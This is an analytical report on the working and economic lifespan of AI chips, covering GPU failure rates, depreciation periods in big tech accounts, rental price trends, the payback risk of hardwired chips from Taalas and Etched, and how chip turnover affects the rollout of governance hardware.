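Operators rarely have to replace an AI chip because of a fault. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects figures from several large clusters, including Delta, a research machine at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Delta's operators replaced four of the 448 A100s they tracked over 895 days, and two of the 608 H100s they tracked over 146 days. Zeoli gives the annual replacement rates as 0.36% for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100.

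If those rates stayed constant, about 2% of A100s and 5% of H100s would need replacing within six years. But the H100 rate is based on only two failures, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year, and five months is too short to show whether failures become more common with age. Zeoli's figures for an older chip cover a longer period. Oak Ridge National Laboratory kept 27,756 V100s busy more than 80% of the time for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a double-bit error, a memory fault that the chip can detect but not correct.

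A much higher failure rate, about 9% a year, comes from misreading Meta's Llama 3 training run. Of the run's 419 unexpected interruptions, 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from their high-bandwidth memory. The run used 16,384 H100s for 54 days, so the annual rate is:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9%

The 9% counts interrupted jobs, not broken chips. According to Zeoli, after most GPU memory faults the chip switches from the damaged row of memory to a spare one and needs only a restart before going back to work. Comparing the 9% with Delta's 0.82% suggests roughly one replacement for every eleven interruptions, although the two clusters may differ in other ways.

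Cloud companies have kept GPUs for much longer than three years. By Zeoli's count, Google Cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, when the model was nine years old, Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 a year earlier, at eight, and both companies had retired the K80 at about seven. Zeoli says none of these retirements happened because the chips had stopped working. A working chip can also become harder to use when software no longer supports it. In August 2025, Nvidia released a version of CUDA that dropped support for the V100's generation.

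The claim that GPUs wear out in one to three years of heavy use goes back to a 2024 post quoting an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Goedecke, a software engineer, doubts that the architect knew the real failure rate, because someone who knew it would probably have given it. Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit from a reputation for long-lived hardware, and Google did not say how many TPUs of the same age it has scrapped.

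A public research centre has less reason to overstate how long its equipment lasts. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French supercomputer Jean Zay uses its GPUs for intensive work for five to six years, keeping them busy 85 to 94% of the time. The centre then moves them to lighter work for several more years.

### Three years or six in the accounts

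Companies usually spread the cost of their servers evenly, by a method called straight-line depreciation:

annual expense = purchase cost ÷ useful life

A company that spends $1 billion on servers records an expense of $333 million a year if it expects them to last three years, or $167 million a year if it expects six. It pays the supplier the same amount in either case. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, compares the periods in large buyers' latest annual reports:

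| Company | Useful life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some equipment | Shortened some from six to five in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Lengthened most to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in the latest report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Lengthened from four to six in fiscal 2023 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Lengthened from five to six in 2023 |

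The date of Microsoft's change comes from Hudson Labs. None of the companies gives a separate figure for AI chips, which they group with ordinary servers and network equipment. Two specialised cloud companies were more cautious in late 2025, with Lambda using a depreciation period of five years and Nebius four, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025).

On 1 January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of their servers' useful lives in opposite directions. Amazon shortened its estimate because technology, particularly AI, was developing faster, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its 2025 annual report. The change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year and reduced its profit by $1.0 billion. Meta lengthened its estimate, which reduced its depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to profit, or $1.00 a share,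 according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Both companies were assessing the same technology, though they may use their servers differently.

Moving to three years would have a much larger effect. Meta's servers and network equipment had cost $98.0 billion by the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, which reproduces the company's filing. If Meta were still depreciating all of it, the annual expense would be $16.3 billion over six years and $32.7 billion over three.

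With the shorter life, this expense would end after three years, and the total would be the same. But a growing company keeps buying more, so the higher expense on its newest equipment outweighs the savings on the old. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, including buildings. For every $100 billion of this that goes on servers, the choice between a three-year and a six-year life changes reported pre-tax profit by $16.7 billion a year.

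In 2026, Microsoft also raised the estimated lifespan of its data centres and office buildings from 15 years to 25, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. That estimate covers buildings, so it has no bearing on how long chips last.

### Why rents fall and sometimes rise

Customers who rent chips care about the cost of the work, so a better new chip limits what the owner of an old one can charge. Suppose a new GPU does four times as much work per hour as an old one and rents for $6.00 an hour. An hour of the old GPU's work costs $1.50 on the new one, so the old GPU can't rent for much more than that. If later chips did 15 times the work for the same rent, the old GPU's rent would fall to $0.40 an hour, which would barely cover the running costs in the earlier example.

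A shortage can raise the old GPU's rent. If the new GPU's rent rises to $10.00, the old one's owner can charge $2.50 for it, even though it hasn't improved. A customer who can't get a new GPU at any price may pay even more for the old one.

Rents for the H100 have moved in both directions. These are prices per GPU per hour, from Zeoli and from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*:

| Date | Kind of rental | Price |
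|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Short-term | Over $8.00 |
| Mid-2024 | Short-term | $4.77 |
| Early 2025 | Short-term | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| 14 September 2026 | Short-term | $2.75 |

The one-year contract price for an H100 rose by 38% in five months, even though Nvidia had already released a better generation of chips. SemiAnalysis attributes this to demand for AI coding tools, open models and generated images and video. Supply was also short. Memory prices had jumped, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, which led some cloud companies to delay or cancel new data centres. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

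SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies in the rental market every month and checks the answers against actual deals. It also arranges some of those deals and sells price data, so it isn't neutral. But Zeoli reports that CoreWeave saw rents rise too, for A100s, H100s and H200s. The recovery was partial, with short-term rents in September 2026 still 24% lower than in early 2025.

The A100 has a longer record. Amazon first rented it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and by September 2026 renting one cost between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs $0.40 an hour to run, so a six-year-old one still earned roughly three times that. In August, CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

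AI shares then fell sharply in the autumn, which could have been an early sign of weaker demand for chips. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares lost 26% in the month to 13 November. It also reports that, according to Carmen Li, the head of the price-data company Silicon Data, rents for certain older GPUs were rising as new ones arrived. Her statement includes no price and covers only some chips. The September figure of $2.75 is from before the fall, and rents fixed by contract would take months to adjust.

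Second-hand prices suggest that old chips are worth less than their rents imply. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that by March 2026 an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory sold on eBay for $1,900, 84% below its original price, and a V100 with 16 gigabytes sold for $60, 99.4% below. Rented out at $1.02 an hour for 70% of the time, a $1,900 A100 would pay for itself in six months, so a buyer ought to be willing to pay much more. Presumably few buyers of a single GPU have the server, data centre space and paying customers needed to earn that rent.

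### The case for a three-year life

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. According to his figures, reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), the H100 makes a profit of $36,000 in its second year and loses over $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman agrees that the hardware can physically run for much longer.

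Brightman's definition of economic life is stricter than the one in the example above. He counts a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and the return investors expect. An owner deciding whether to switch off an old chip should ignore the purchase price, because switching it off doesn't bring the money back. Brightman's test is better suited to judging whether the purchase was worthwhile.

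Even by the stricter test, the answer for the H100 depends on the rent. Zeoli assumes a cost of $40,000, including a share of the server, network and storage. Over six years that is $6,667 a year in depreciation. At the start of the fourth year, $20,000 of the cost remains, and investors who expect 10% would want another $2,000:

- At $1.70 an hour, the H100 earns about $7,970 after running costs and falls $700 short.
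- At $2.35 an hour, it earns about $11,960 and has $3,290 left over.

The difference between the October 2025 and March 2026 prices is therefore enough to decide whether a four-year-old H100 passes.

A shortage of electricity strengthens Brightman's case. New chips do much more work per watt, so an old chip that still covers its own costs may be using power that a new one could use better. Suppose two old GPUs draw as much power as one new GPU. If each old one earns $0.80 an hour after running costs, the pair earns $1.60. If the new one would earn $3.00 after all its costs, including its purchase, the owner should replace the pair. But the owner can do that only if a new GPU is available, so the old pair will stay in use while chips are scarcer than power.

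### Burry's $176 billion

Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 collapse of the US housing market, thinks big technology companies are overstating their profits by understating depreciation. In November 2025 he estimated that they would understate it by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era".

Burry is right that the companies have lengthened the assumed lives of their servers, but most of the changes came before the boom in AI spending. SiliconANGLE traces them back to January 2020, when Amazon found that its ordinary servers stayed useful for more than three years and raised the assumed life to four. By 2023 or 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all assumed six years. Experience with ordinary servers doesn't show that six years is right for AI chips, and Amazon has since moved some of its equipment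 back to five. But the word "fraud" is hard to justify, because the companies publish the periods they use, and Amazon and Meta published how much their latest changes affected profit.

He then points out that Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months. His critics generally accept this but dispute his next step, that each new generation shortens the economic life of earlier ones. Rising rents for the H100 and a six-year-old A100 that earns three times its running cost are strong evidence against a very short life. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Fortune (2025) reports that the investment research firm Alpine Macro also considers the fears overstated.

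But this evidence comes from a period of shortage. Duprey notes that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips could ease the shortage and weaken demand for old ones. In August Nvidia told investors it expected supply to remain tight at least until the end of its 2028 financial year. If supply catches up sooner, rents could fall quickly again, and the companies would still have several years of depreciation to charge on chips bought at the peak.

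Burry's total of $176 billion over three years, or about $59 billion a year, depends heavily on the useful life he assumes. If the right period were three years rather than six, the companies would be understating depreciation by a sixth of the equipment's cost each year, which implies that the equipment cost about $352 billion. That is plausible, since the companies plan to spend more than twice as much in 2026 alone. But if the right period were five years, as SiliconANGLE expects to become normal, the understatement on the same equipment would be under $12 billion a year, or $35 billion over the three years. The rental evidence so far fits the smaller figure better.

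Zeoli thinks six years is a reasonable life but that companies spread the cost wrongly within it, because a chip earns most in its first years. This is Zeoli's calculation for an H100 bought for $40,000 in the second half of 2023, with an assumed rent of $2.35 from the fourth year. The alternative, called sum-of-years-digits, charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21:

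| Year | Earned after running costs | Straight-line depreciation | Sum-of-years-digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 | $11,400 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 | $9,500 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 | $7,600 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $5,700 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $3,800 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $6,667 | $1,900 |

With straight-line depreciation, the owner's reported profit falls from $25,800 in the first year to $5,300 in the sixth. The alternative method fits the first year much better, but it records too little depreciation in the last year if rents stay as high as Zeoli assumes.

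In a fleet of constant size, the high profits on new chips and low profits on old ones balance out. But when a fleet grows by 50% a year, 61% of its chips are at most two years old. Zeoli calculates that straight-line depreciation then takes 31% of the fleet's earnings, compared with 40% in a fleet that isn't growing. A fast-growing company therefore looks more profitable than it will when growth stops, even if every chip lasts exactly six years. Lenders already allow for this by typically requiring loans secured on GPUs to be repaid within three to five years, while the customer's contract is still running.

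### What a working old chip proves

Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that both sides infer too much from the fact that old chips still work. Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, reconstructed Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data to see how much an outsider could learn about it. Meta was the easiest company to study because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals and, by Rajgopal's account, doesn't rent computing power to others. The assumptions are all in a public spreadsheet, but Meta could replace them with facts. Rajgopal wants companies to publish what investors need to check the accounts and the returns separately.

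One difficulty is that a chip has several values at once. Take a chip that Meta bought three years ago for $40,000:

- Its historical cost, less three of six years' depreciation, is $20,000.
- Its value in use is what it will still earn inside Meta, for instance by choosing which advertisements to show. That might be $25,000, but only Meta can estimate it.
- Its exit value is what a buyer would pay today, perhaps $10,000.
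- Its replacement value is the cost of buying the same capability now. If a new $45,000 chip does three times as much work, that is $15,000.

Meta doesn't have to write down a chip just because its resale value is low. Under US rules, a company first compares the book value with all the cash it expects from using and then selling the equipment, and it usually does this for a group of assets. A few obsolete chips can therefore stay in the accounts at well above their market price, as long as Meta expects the whole group to bring in enough cash to cover its book value.

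A chip can lose most of its value in its first three years and still be running in its eighth, so a long working life doesn't show that straight-line depreciation was right or that the chip was a good investment. If a $40,000 chip earns $8,000 a year after running costs for exactly six years, a six-year accounting life is correct and the owner gets back $48,000. That is a return of only about 5.5% a year, so investors who could have earned 10% elsewhere would have been better off doing that.

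Rajgopal also separates both questions from what a company must spend just to keep its position. Brightman thinks this takes about two-thirds of the largest companies' spending on AI. But the total computing power of the chips sold has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so replacing the capacity of all the chips sold three years ago would take only around 6% of the capacity sold today. Brightman's figure makes more sense as the cost of keeping up with competitors, who are also buying the newest chips.

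### From training to lesser work

An old chip stays worth running largely because its owner can move it to less demanding work. SiliconANGLE divides a GPU's six years into three stages: training models in the first two years, answering users' questions (inference) in the third and fourth, and batch work such as data analysis in the fifth and sixth. A slow chip delays the others in training but not in inference, where small groups of chips each serve their own users. Batch work doesn't need immediate answers, so a slow chip is good enough if it is cheap to run. Many of the companies SiliconANGLE covers sponsor it, but the Jean Zay supercomputer's practice of moving GPUs to lighter work after five or six years supports the general idea.

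Chips don't have to move from training to inference as they age. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's newest 72-GPU racks are the best hardware for inference on some of the largest models, while the H100 can still offer the best value for some training. It might therefore make sense for an owner of old H100s to keep training smaller models on them and use the new racks for inference.

Even the V100, at $60, has some use. *DumpsterCluster* is about serving LLaMA-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on GPUs of this kind. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so nine 16-gigabyte cards, costing $540 in total, could hold it. A working system would also need servers, extra memory for users' conversations, and a lot of electricity.

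GPUs benefit most from being moved to other work, because they can do almost any of it and have the most potential users. Google's eight-year-old TPUs show that specialised accelerators can also last, at least when the owner has plenty of suitable work and engineers who know the chips. A chip built for one model architecture can move to lower-value work only if that work uses the same architecture. A chip with one model built into its circuits becomes useless once people stop wanting that model.

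## When a fixed-function chip is overtaken before it pays for itself

A GPU usually loses its value gradually, but a fixed-function chip can lose almost all of its value within weeks. If that happens before the chip has earned back its price, the owner loses money even though the chip still works.

A better model, a new model architecture or a cheaper general-purpose chip could each cause this, but they don't affect every chip in the same way:

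| What appears | Chip for one model | Chip for one architecture | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better model with the same architecture | Loses its work as users switch | Loads the new weights and carries on | Loads the new weights and carries on |
| A better architecture | Loses its work | Loses its work | Runs the new architecture, perhaps slowly at first |
| A cheaper GPU | Earns less | Earns less | Earns less, if it is an older one |

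Better models appear far more often than better architectures. The transformer dates from 2017, and most language models still use some form of it. Cheaper GPUs lower the price of a fixed-function chip's work month by month, but they rarely end that work all at once.

### How long a model has to last

Suppose a chip with one model built in costs $12,000 and earns $1,000 a month after running costs. It needs 12 months to earn back its price, and the hardware could last for 60. Nobody knows when users will abandon the model, so assume that the chance is the same every month. The chip's expected earnings are then:

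expected earnings = m × (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

Here m is the monthly margin, r is the monthly rate at which models lose their users, and T is the chip's physical life in months. The probability that the chip still has work after t months is e^(−rt). Multiplying this by m and integrating from t = 0 to T gives the formula for the expected total margin.

If the model lasts 18 months on average, r is 1/18 and the owner can expect the chip to earn about $17,400, a profit of $5,400. If it lasts nine months on average, the owner can expect the chip to earn $9,000, a loss of $3,000.

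| Average life of the model | Expected earnings | Chance that the chip earns back $12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $3,000 | 2% |
| 9 months | $9,000 | 26% |
| 12 months | $11,900 | 37% |
| 18 months | $17,400 | 51% |
| 36 months | $29,200 | 72% |

Even with an average life of 18 months, the chip fails to pay for itself about half the time. The expected profit comes from the cases where the model lasts for years. Buying 10,000 of the same chip doesn't spread this risk, because they would all become obsolete at the same time. Buying chips for several different models would spread it somewhat, unless one new model replaced all of those models.

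Making the chip more durable barely raises its expected earnings. With a nine-month model, doubling the chip's physical life from 60 months to 120 would add about $11.

The calculation doesn't discount later earnings. Discounting them at 10% a year would reduce the $17,400 to about $15,300. The calculation also assumes a constant margin, although cheaper GPUs would probably reduce it. If the margin fell by 18% a year, the chip would earn about $13,700, and if it fell by 40% a year, about $10,200. A chip whose model lasts 18 months on average could therefore still lose money because of competition from GPUs.

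Resale would help the owner, but few people will buy a chip once its model is no longer wanted. Assuming a constant monthly chance of abandonment is also unrealistic, since users are less likely to abandon a model in its second month than in its second year. If every model lasted exactly 18 months, a chip that entered service on the day its model was released would earn $18,000 and always repay its price.

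### Taalas and the hardwired Llama

The Toronto start-up Taalas makes the most extreme kind of fixed-function chip. The chip stores most of a model's weights in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes when it lays down the chip's wiring.

Taalas's chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says a single transistor can store a four-bit weight and multiply by it, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). He called this "a clever trick" and wouldn't explain it. A separate block of rewritable memory holds the user's conversation.

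Taalas unveiled its first chip, the HC1, in February 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The company says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* also claims that the chip costs a twentieth as much to build as the state of the art and uses a tenth of the power.

Taalas's claimed speed is accurate, or close to it. Heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 tokens per second in a trial of the public chatbot. That is about eight times the 1,936 that Artificial Analysis measured for Cerebras on the same model, and about 70 times Nvidia's own figure of 230 for its H200. The claims about cost and power had no outside support at launch, and Taalas had not announced a price.

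The chip also gives up some quality for speed. It stores the weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and Bajic acknowledges that its answers are somewhat worse than a GPU's. Techzine describes the model itself as comparatively weak even by 2024 standards, and heise online points out that a compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5 hobby computer. The model came out in July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*), so it was already 19 months old when the chip appeared.

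Customers can set how much text the model considers at once, up to a limit, and fine-tune it with low-rank adapters. These are small extra matrices, held in the rewritable memory, that adjust the results of the fixed weights. An adapter might get the model to use a company's product names or preferred tone. It can't make Llama 3.1 much better, and the HC1 can't run any other model.

Model size is a harder limit. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and Taalas said its second generation, the HC2, would hold up to 20 billion. Larger models have to be split across several chips. According to Wccftech's *This new AI chipmaker Taalas hard wires AI models into silicon*, Taalas reported 12,000 tokens per second for each user on DeepSeek-R1 with 30 chips. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, so each of the 30 chips would have to hold about 22 billion, and running the model on HC1s would take 84 chips.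 The 30-chip figure therefore makes sense only for the HC2, which Taalas did not plan to deploy until winter.

Paresh Kharya, the company's vice-president of products, told The Next Platform that models with trillions of weights would need only a few tens of chips. At 20 billion weights per chip, a model with one trillion weights would need 50 chips, and one with two trillion would need 100.

To build a chip for a new model, Taalas changes only two layers of metal wiring, out of more than 100 layers in total according to SiliconANGLE. The company says it can go from finished weights to working cards in two months. But according to SiliconANGLE, the two months run only to tape-out, when the design goes to the factory, so manufacturing would take additional time. A large model would also take more work than a small one, because each chip holds a different part of the model and presumably needs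 its own version of the two layers. DeepSeek-R1 would need about 34 versions on the HC2.

AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 (AMD, 2026) and completed the purchase on 17 November (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). It will pay between about $1.5 billion and $2.9 billion in cash and shares, depending on whether certain conditions are met. Taalas had spent $30 million to develop its first product, so even the lower price shows that AMD values the technology and the engineers. It doesn't show that a customer can make money from a chip that runs only one model. XPU.pub, a chip-industry analysis site, wrote in August that a customer's endorsement would help to overcome scepticism.

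### Etched's bet on the transformer

Etched, a start-up in San Jose, took a smaller risk. In 2024 it announced Sohu, a chip that could load any weights but run only transformers. It could not run the recommendation models behind Instagram's advertisements, or AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes. In the announcement, *Etched is Making the Biggest Bet in AI*, the company admitted that "our chips will be useless" if another architecture replaced the transformer.

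Etched argued that GPUs waste most of their silicon. By its count, the circuits for matrix multiplication use only 2.7 billion of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or about 3%. Sohu would devote much more of its space to them. The 3% figure overstates the waste, because many of the other transistors provide memory and connections that any fast AI chip needs.

In 2024, the company claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips could process 500,000 tokens per second on a Llama model with 70 billion weights and would replace 160 H100s. By its own account, its first prototype came off TSMC's production line only in 2026, so those figures must have been projections.

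Etched also argued that if a company spends $10 billion on running its models, a 1% saving is worth $100 million, enough to pay for a chip project that Etched estimated at $50 million to $100 million. That is convincing as long as the model architecture lasts until the company has spent the $10 billion. If the architecture changed after the first $1 billion, the chip would have to save 10% to recover the same $100 million.

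Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, reports that Etched had switched from its original, narrower design to accelerators that support a variety of model architectures. The company delivered its first rack in July to Jane Street, a trading firm, and built a 2-megawatt cluster at its headquarters where other potential customers can test the chips.

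It is hard to tell how much of the new design is still fixed. The chips are for inference only, according to *$10 billion startup gets SK Hynix backing to build a transformer* (Udinmwen, 2026). Etched says their arithmetic circuits run at less than half the voltage of most AI accelerators, which allows more computing in the same space, but it hasn't explained how the circuits work. Deutscher presumes that they are optimised for matrix multiplication and a simpler operation on rows of numbers, both of which almost every neural network uses. On that evidence, the product is a programmable accelerator restricted to inference, and a new architecture would probably slow it down rather than make it useless.

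A likely reason for the change is that "transformer" has become a less precise description. Qwen3.5, the open model in the Ironwood test, uses a recurrent method instead of ordinary attention in most of its layers. Sohu's designers said it could handle small changes to the transformer but not recurrent networks. It is unclear whether the 2024 design could have run Qwen3.5 efficiently, and a customer would have had to guess before buying.

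GPUs also kept improving while Etched was at work. In its 2024 announcement, Etched claimed that Sohu was ten times faster and cheaper than Nvidia's forthcoming B200. If GPUs improved 1.5-fold a year, as in the earlier design example, a tenfold advantage would have shrunk to about 4.4-fold by the time the first rack arrived two years later.

Investors don't seem worried. In August 2026 Etched raised $700 million at a valuation of $21 billion, about double that of a few weeks earlier. Jane Street, Etched's first customer, led the round, so it also has a financial stake in the product's success. The valuation mostly reflects hopes for chips that Etched hasn't sold yet. It will take a year or two of use to find out whether the first racks pay for themselves.

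### What happened to mining chips

Etched's announcement cited bitcoin mining, where specialised chips replaced GPUs, as a precedent. Bitcoin miners compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and they once did this on GPUs. According to Etched, throwing a GPU away became cheaper than mining with it when dedicated mining chips arrived in 2014, though the first dedicated machines shipped in 2013.

Bitcoin has used the same puzzle since 2009, so only better mining chips have made its older ones obsolete. Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, is a closer parallel to AI. It stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and machines built for its puzzle lost their main source of income that day. The manufacturer Bitmain had started selling its newest Ethereum machine, the Antminer E9, only that July.

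Owners of these machines could switch to smaller currencies with similar puzzles, but so many switched that mining them earned little. People who had mined Ethereum on GPUs lost the same income, but they could sell their cards to gamers or use them for other work.

Ethereum's developers had announced the change years in advance but postponed it several times, so someone who bought an E9 that summer was knowingly betting on another postponement. Buyers of a chip with a built-in model get much less warning, because AI developers rarely announce a release more than a few weeks ahead.

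### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that chips also influence the direction of progress in AI. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had worked out most of the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time ran them poorly, and the field spent much of the next two decades on other approaches. GPUs, developed for video games, turned out to suit neural networks very well. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

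Hooker worried that specialised chips would make the hardware lottery harder to escape. If nearly all chips are good at one kind of model, a researcher with a different idea has to test it on hardware that makes it look slow and expensive. TPU users already face a mild version of this problem when they choose a model's shape.

Etched treated the lottery as a reason to buy its chips. It predicted that once transformer chips were on the market, any rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers ran on its Sohu chip. By its own figures, one Sohu did the work of 20 H100 GPUs. If a Sohu cost the same as an H100, a rival architecture on GPUs would be cheaper only if it needed less than a twentieth of the computing that a transformer did. Specialised chips could therefore delay the change of architecture that would make them worthless.

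This protection depends on such chips being common. A single rack at a trading firm won't influence what researchers at Google or DeepSeek decide to build. Those researchers also develop new architectures on hardware that can train models, which Sohu could not do. A new architecture might also win customers by giving better answers, even if it costs more to run. Etched itself chose to support more architectures, which suggests that it stopped relying on this protection.

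Chips built for a single model get even less protection. Hardware that favours transformers also favours the next transformer, so it does nothing to keep Llama 3.1 in use. A company that owns many Llama chips has a reason to keep offering Llama, but competitors without those chips can switch to a better model. Where specialisation does slow change, the chip owners benefit, but everyone else may wait longer for a better kind of AI.

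### Four defences and the pace of 2026

By August 2026 new models were arriving almost monthly, according to The Next Web's *‘No one-size-fits-all’*. Most of them don't make any particular older model obsolete. If one new model appears each month, the replacement rate in the payback formula is the chance that it draws away the chip's users. For the $12,000 chip in the example, the break-even chance is about 1 in 12. That chip can pay for itself despite monthly releases, but not if one release in nine draws its users away.

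The Next Platform had argued in February that the time between major releases was getting longer and that people were becoming attached to the models they used. Some users were attached enough to complain loudly when OpenAI moved them to GPT-5, but their attachment didn't prevent the move. A model's developer decides when to retire it, unless customers run the model themselves.

The risk is smaller for a large developer than for a company that puts open models on chips. The developer has the weights before the public does, so it could order chips two months before release and have them ready on release day. It could also promise to keep the model available for, say, two years. The Next Platform suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI might order such chips, but neither is known to have done so.

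Taalas's main defence is that it can redesign chips cheaply. Kharya says training a model costs 100 times as much as having Taalas make a chip for it. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, having the chip made would cost $10 million, or $1,000 per chip when spread over an order of 10,000. The cost may fall further. Futurum argues in *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) that AI tools are making it much cheaper to start a chip design.

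But a cheap redesign helps only with the next chip. Nobody can change the wiring of a finished one, so the owner still loses whatever it hasn't yet earned back on the old chips. According to The Next Platform, a customer might sensibly order a few hundred thousand of these chips, or even a few million. At $12,000 each, 300,000 chips would put $3.6 billion at risk on a single model, and the design cost would be trivial by comparison.

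The two-month wait for chips also shortens the time they have to earn back their price. If a model is used for nine months after its release, chips that arrive two months in have only seven. If the chance of a model losing its users is the same every month, a model with an average life of nine months has a 20% chance of losing them before the first chips arrive.

A short payback period would solve most of this. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Taalas raises $169M to embed AI models directly into silicon* (2026), Bajic argued that the economics work if customers accept models that are at least three months old. That isn't enough for the $12,000 chip, which takes two months to prepare and another 12 to pay for itself, so it would have to keep its users until the model was 14 months old. But if Taalas's chips really cost a twentieth as much as a $30,000 GPU, or $1,500, and still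 earned $1,000 a month, they would pay for themselves in six weeks, when the model was three and a half months old.

Whether a hardwired chip pays for itself in time therefore depends heavily on the claimed 20-fold saving, which has the least evidence behind it. If the saving is real, cheaper GPUs aren't much of a threat either, because GPUs improving 1.5-fold a year would need more than seven years to catch up. If the saving is much smaller, or customers will pay only a little for answers from a weak model, the chip will pay for itself only if its model stays popular for a year or more.

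Some models stay in use for a long time. Bajic pointed to the continuing commercial demand for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. A bank that has tested a model for sorting its mail may prefer to keep it rather than test a newer one, even if the newer one is more capable. According to XPU.pub, the risk of obsolescence outweighs the gains in most cases, but embedded systems and others that people rarely update are an exception, such as a camera that only has to recognise a few kinds of object.

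The problem for Taalas is that it is targeting data centres rather than embedded systems, and leaves models that run directly on devices to others, according to heise online. An HC1 card uses about 200 watts, far too much for a small camera. Data centres also have stable work, but their owners can already do it on old GPUs that have paid for themselves. A new chip therefore has to beat a GPU whose only remaining costs are power and space.

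Combining hardwired chips with GPUs limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a service needs the computing power of 1,000 chips, and demand for one of its models never falls below a fifth of that. The owner could buy 200 hardwired chips to meet this steady demand and use GPUs for the rest. The hardwired chips would always be busy, and $2.4 million would be at risk. If a better model came out, the GPUs could start running it the same day, while the owner decided whether to have new chips made.

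AMD seems to be planning something like this, since it intends to sell Taalas's technology in systems with its own Instinct GPUs. A hardwired chip could run the small model that does the guessing in the guess-and-check arrangement Nvidia describes for Groq's chips. A wrong guess only wastes time, so the small model's weaknesses wouldn't affect the quality of the answer. But its guesses have to resemble the large model's output, so the chip would probably guess right less often each time the owner replaced the large model.

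AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, doesn't expect hardwired chips to take over. In July she said that no single kind of chip suits every job, but that GPUs would remain most of the market because they can adapt to new models (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*). AMD sells GPUs, so she would be expected to say this, but a few weeks later she agreed to pay up to $2.9 billion for the leading alternative.

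## How chip turnover and specialisation affect governance

A law that requires a security feature in AI chips can change only the chips made after it takes effect. Chips already in use, known as the installed base, stay as they are until somebody modifies or replaces them. CNAS estimated, in research by Aarne and colleagues, that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure governance hardware. Ansari, citing the same research, adds another four years before enough chips have it. If companies started today, they would therefore reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

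### How quickly new chips take over

The four years for spreading depend mostly on how fast companies add new chips. Suppose installed computing power grows by a factor of g each year, no old chip retires, and every new chip has the feature. After t years the total is g^t times its original size, and the old chips provide only 1/g^t of it. So:

share of computing power with the feature = 1 − g^(−t)

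| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 67% | 89% | 96% | 99% |
| 2.5 times | 60% | 84% | 94% | 97% |
| 1.3 times | 23% | 41% | 54% | 65% |

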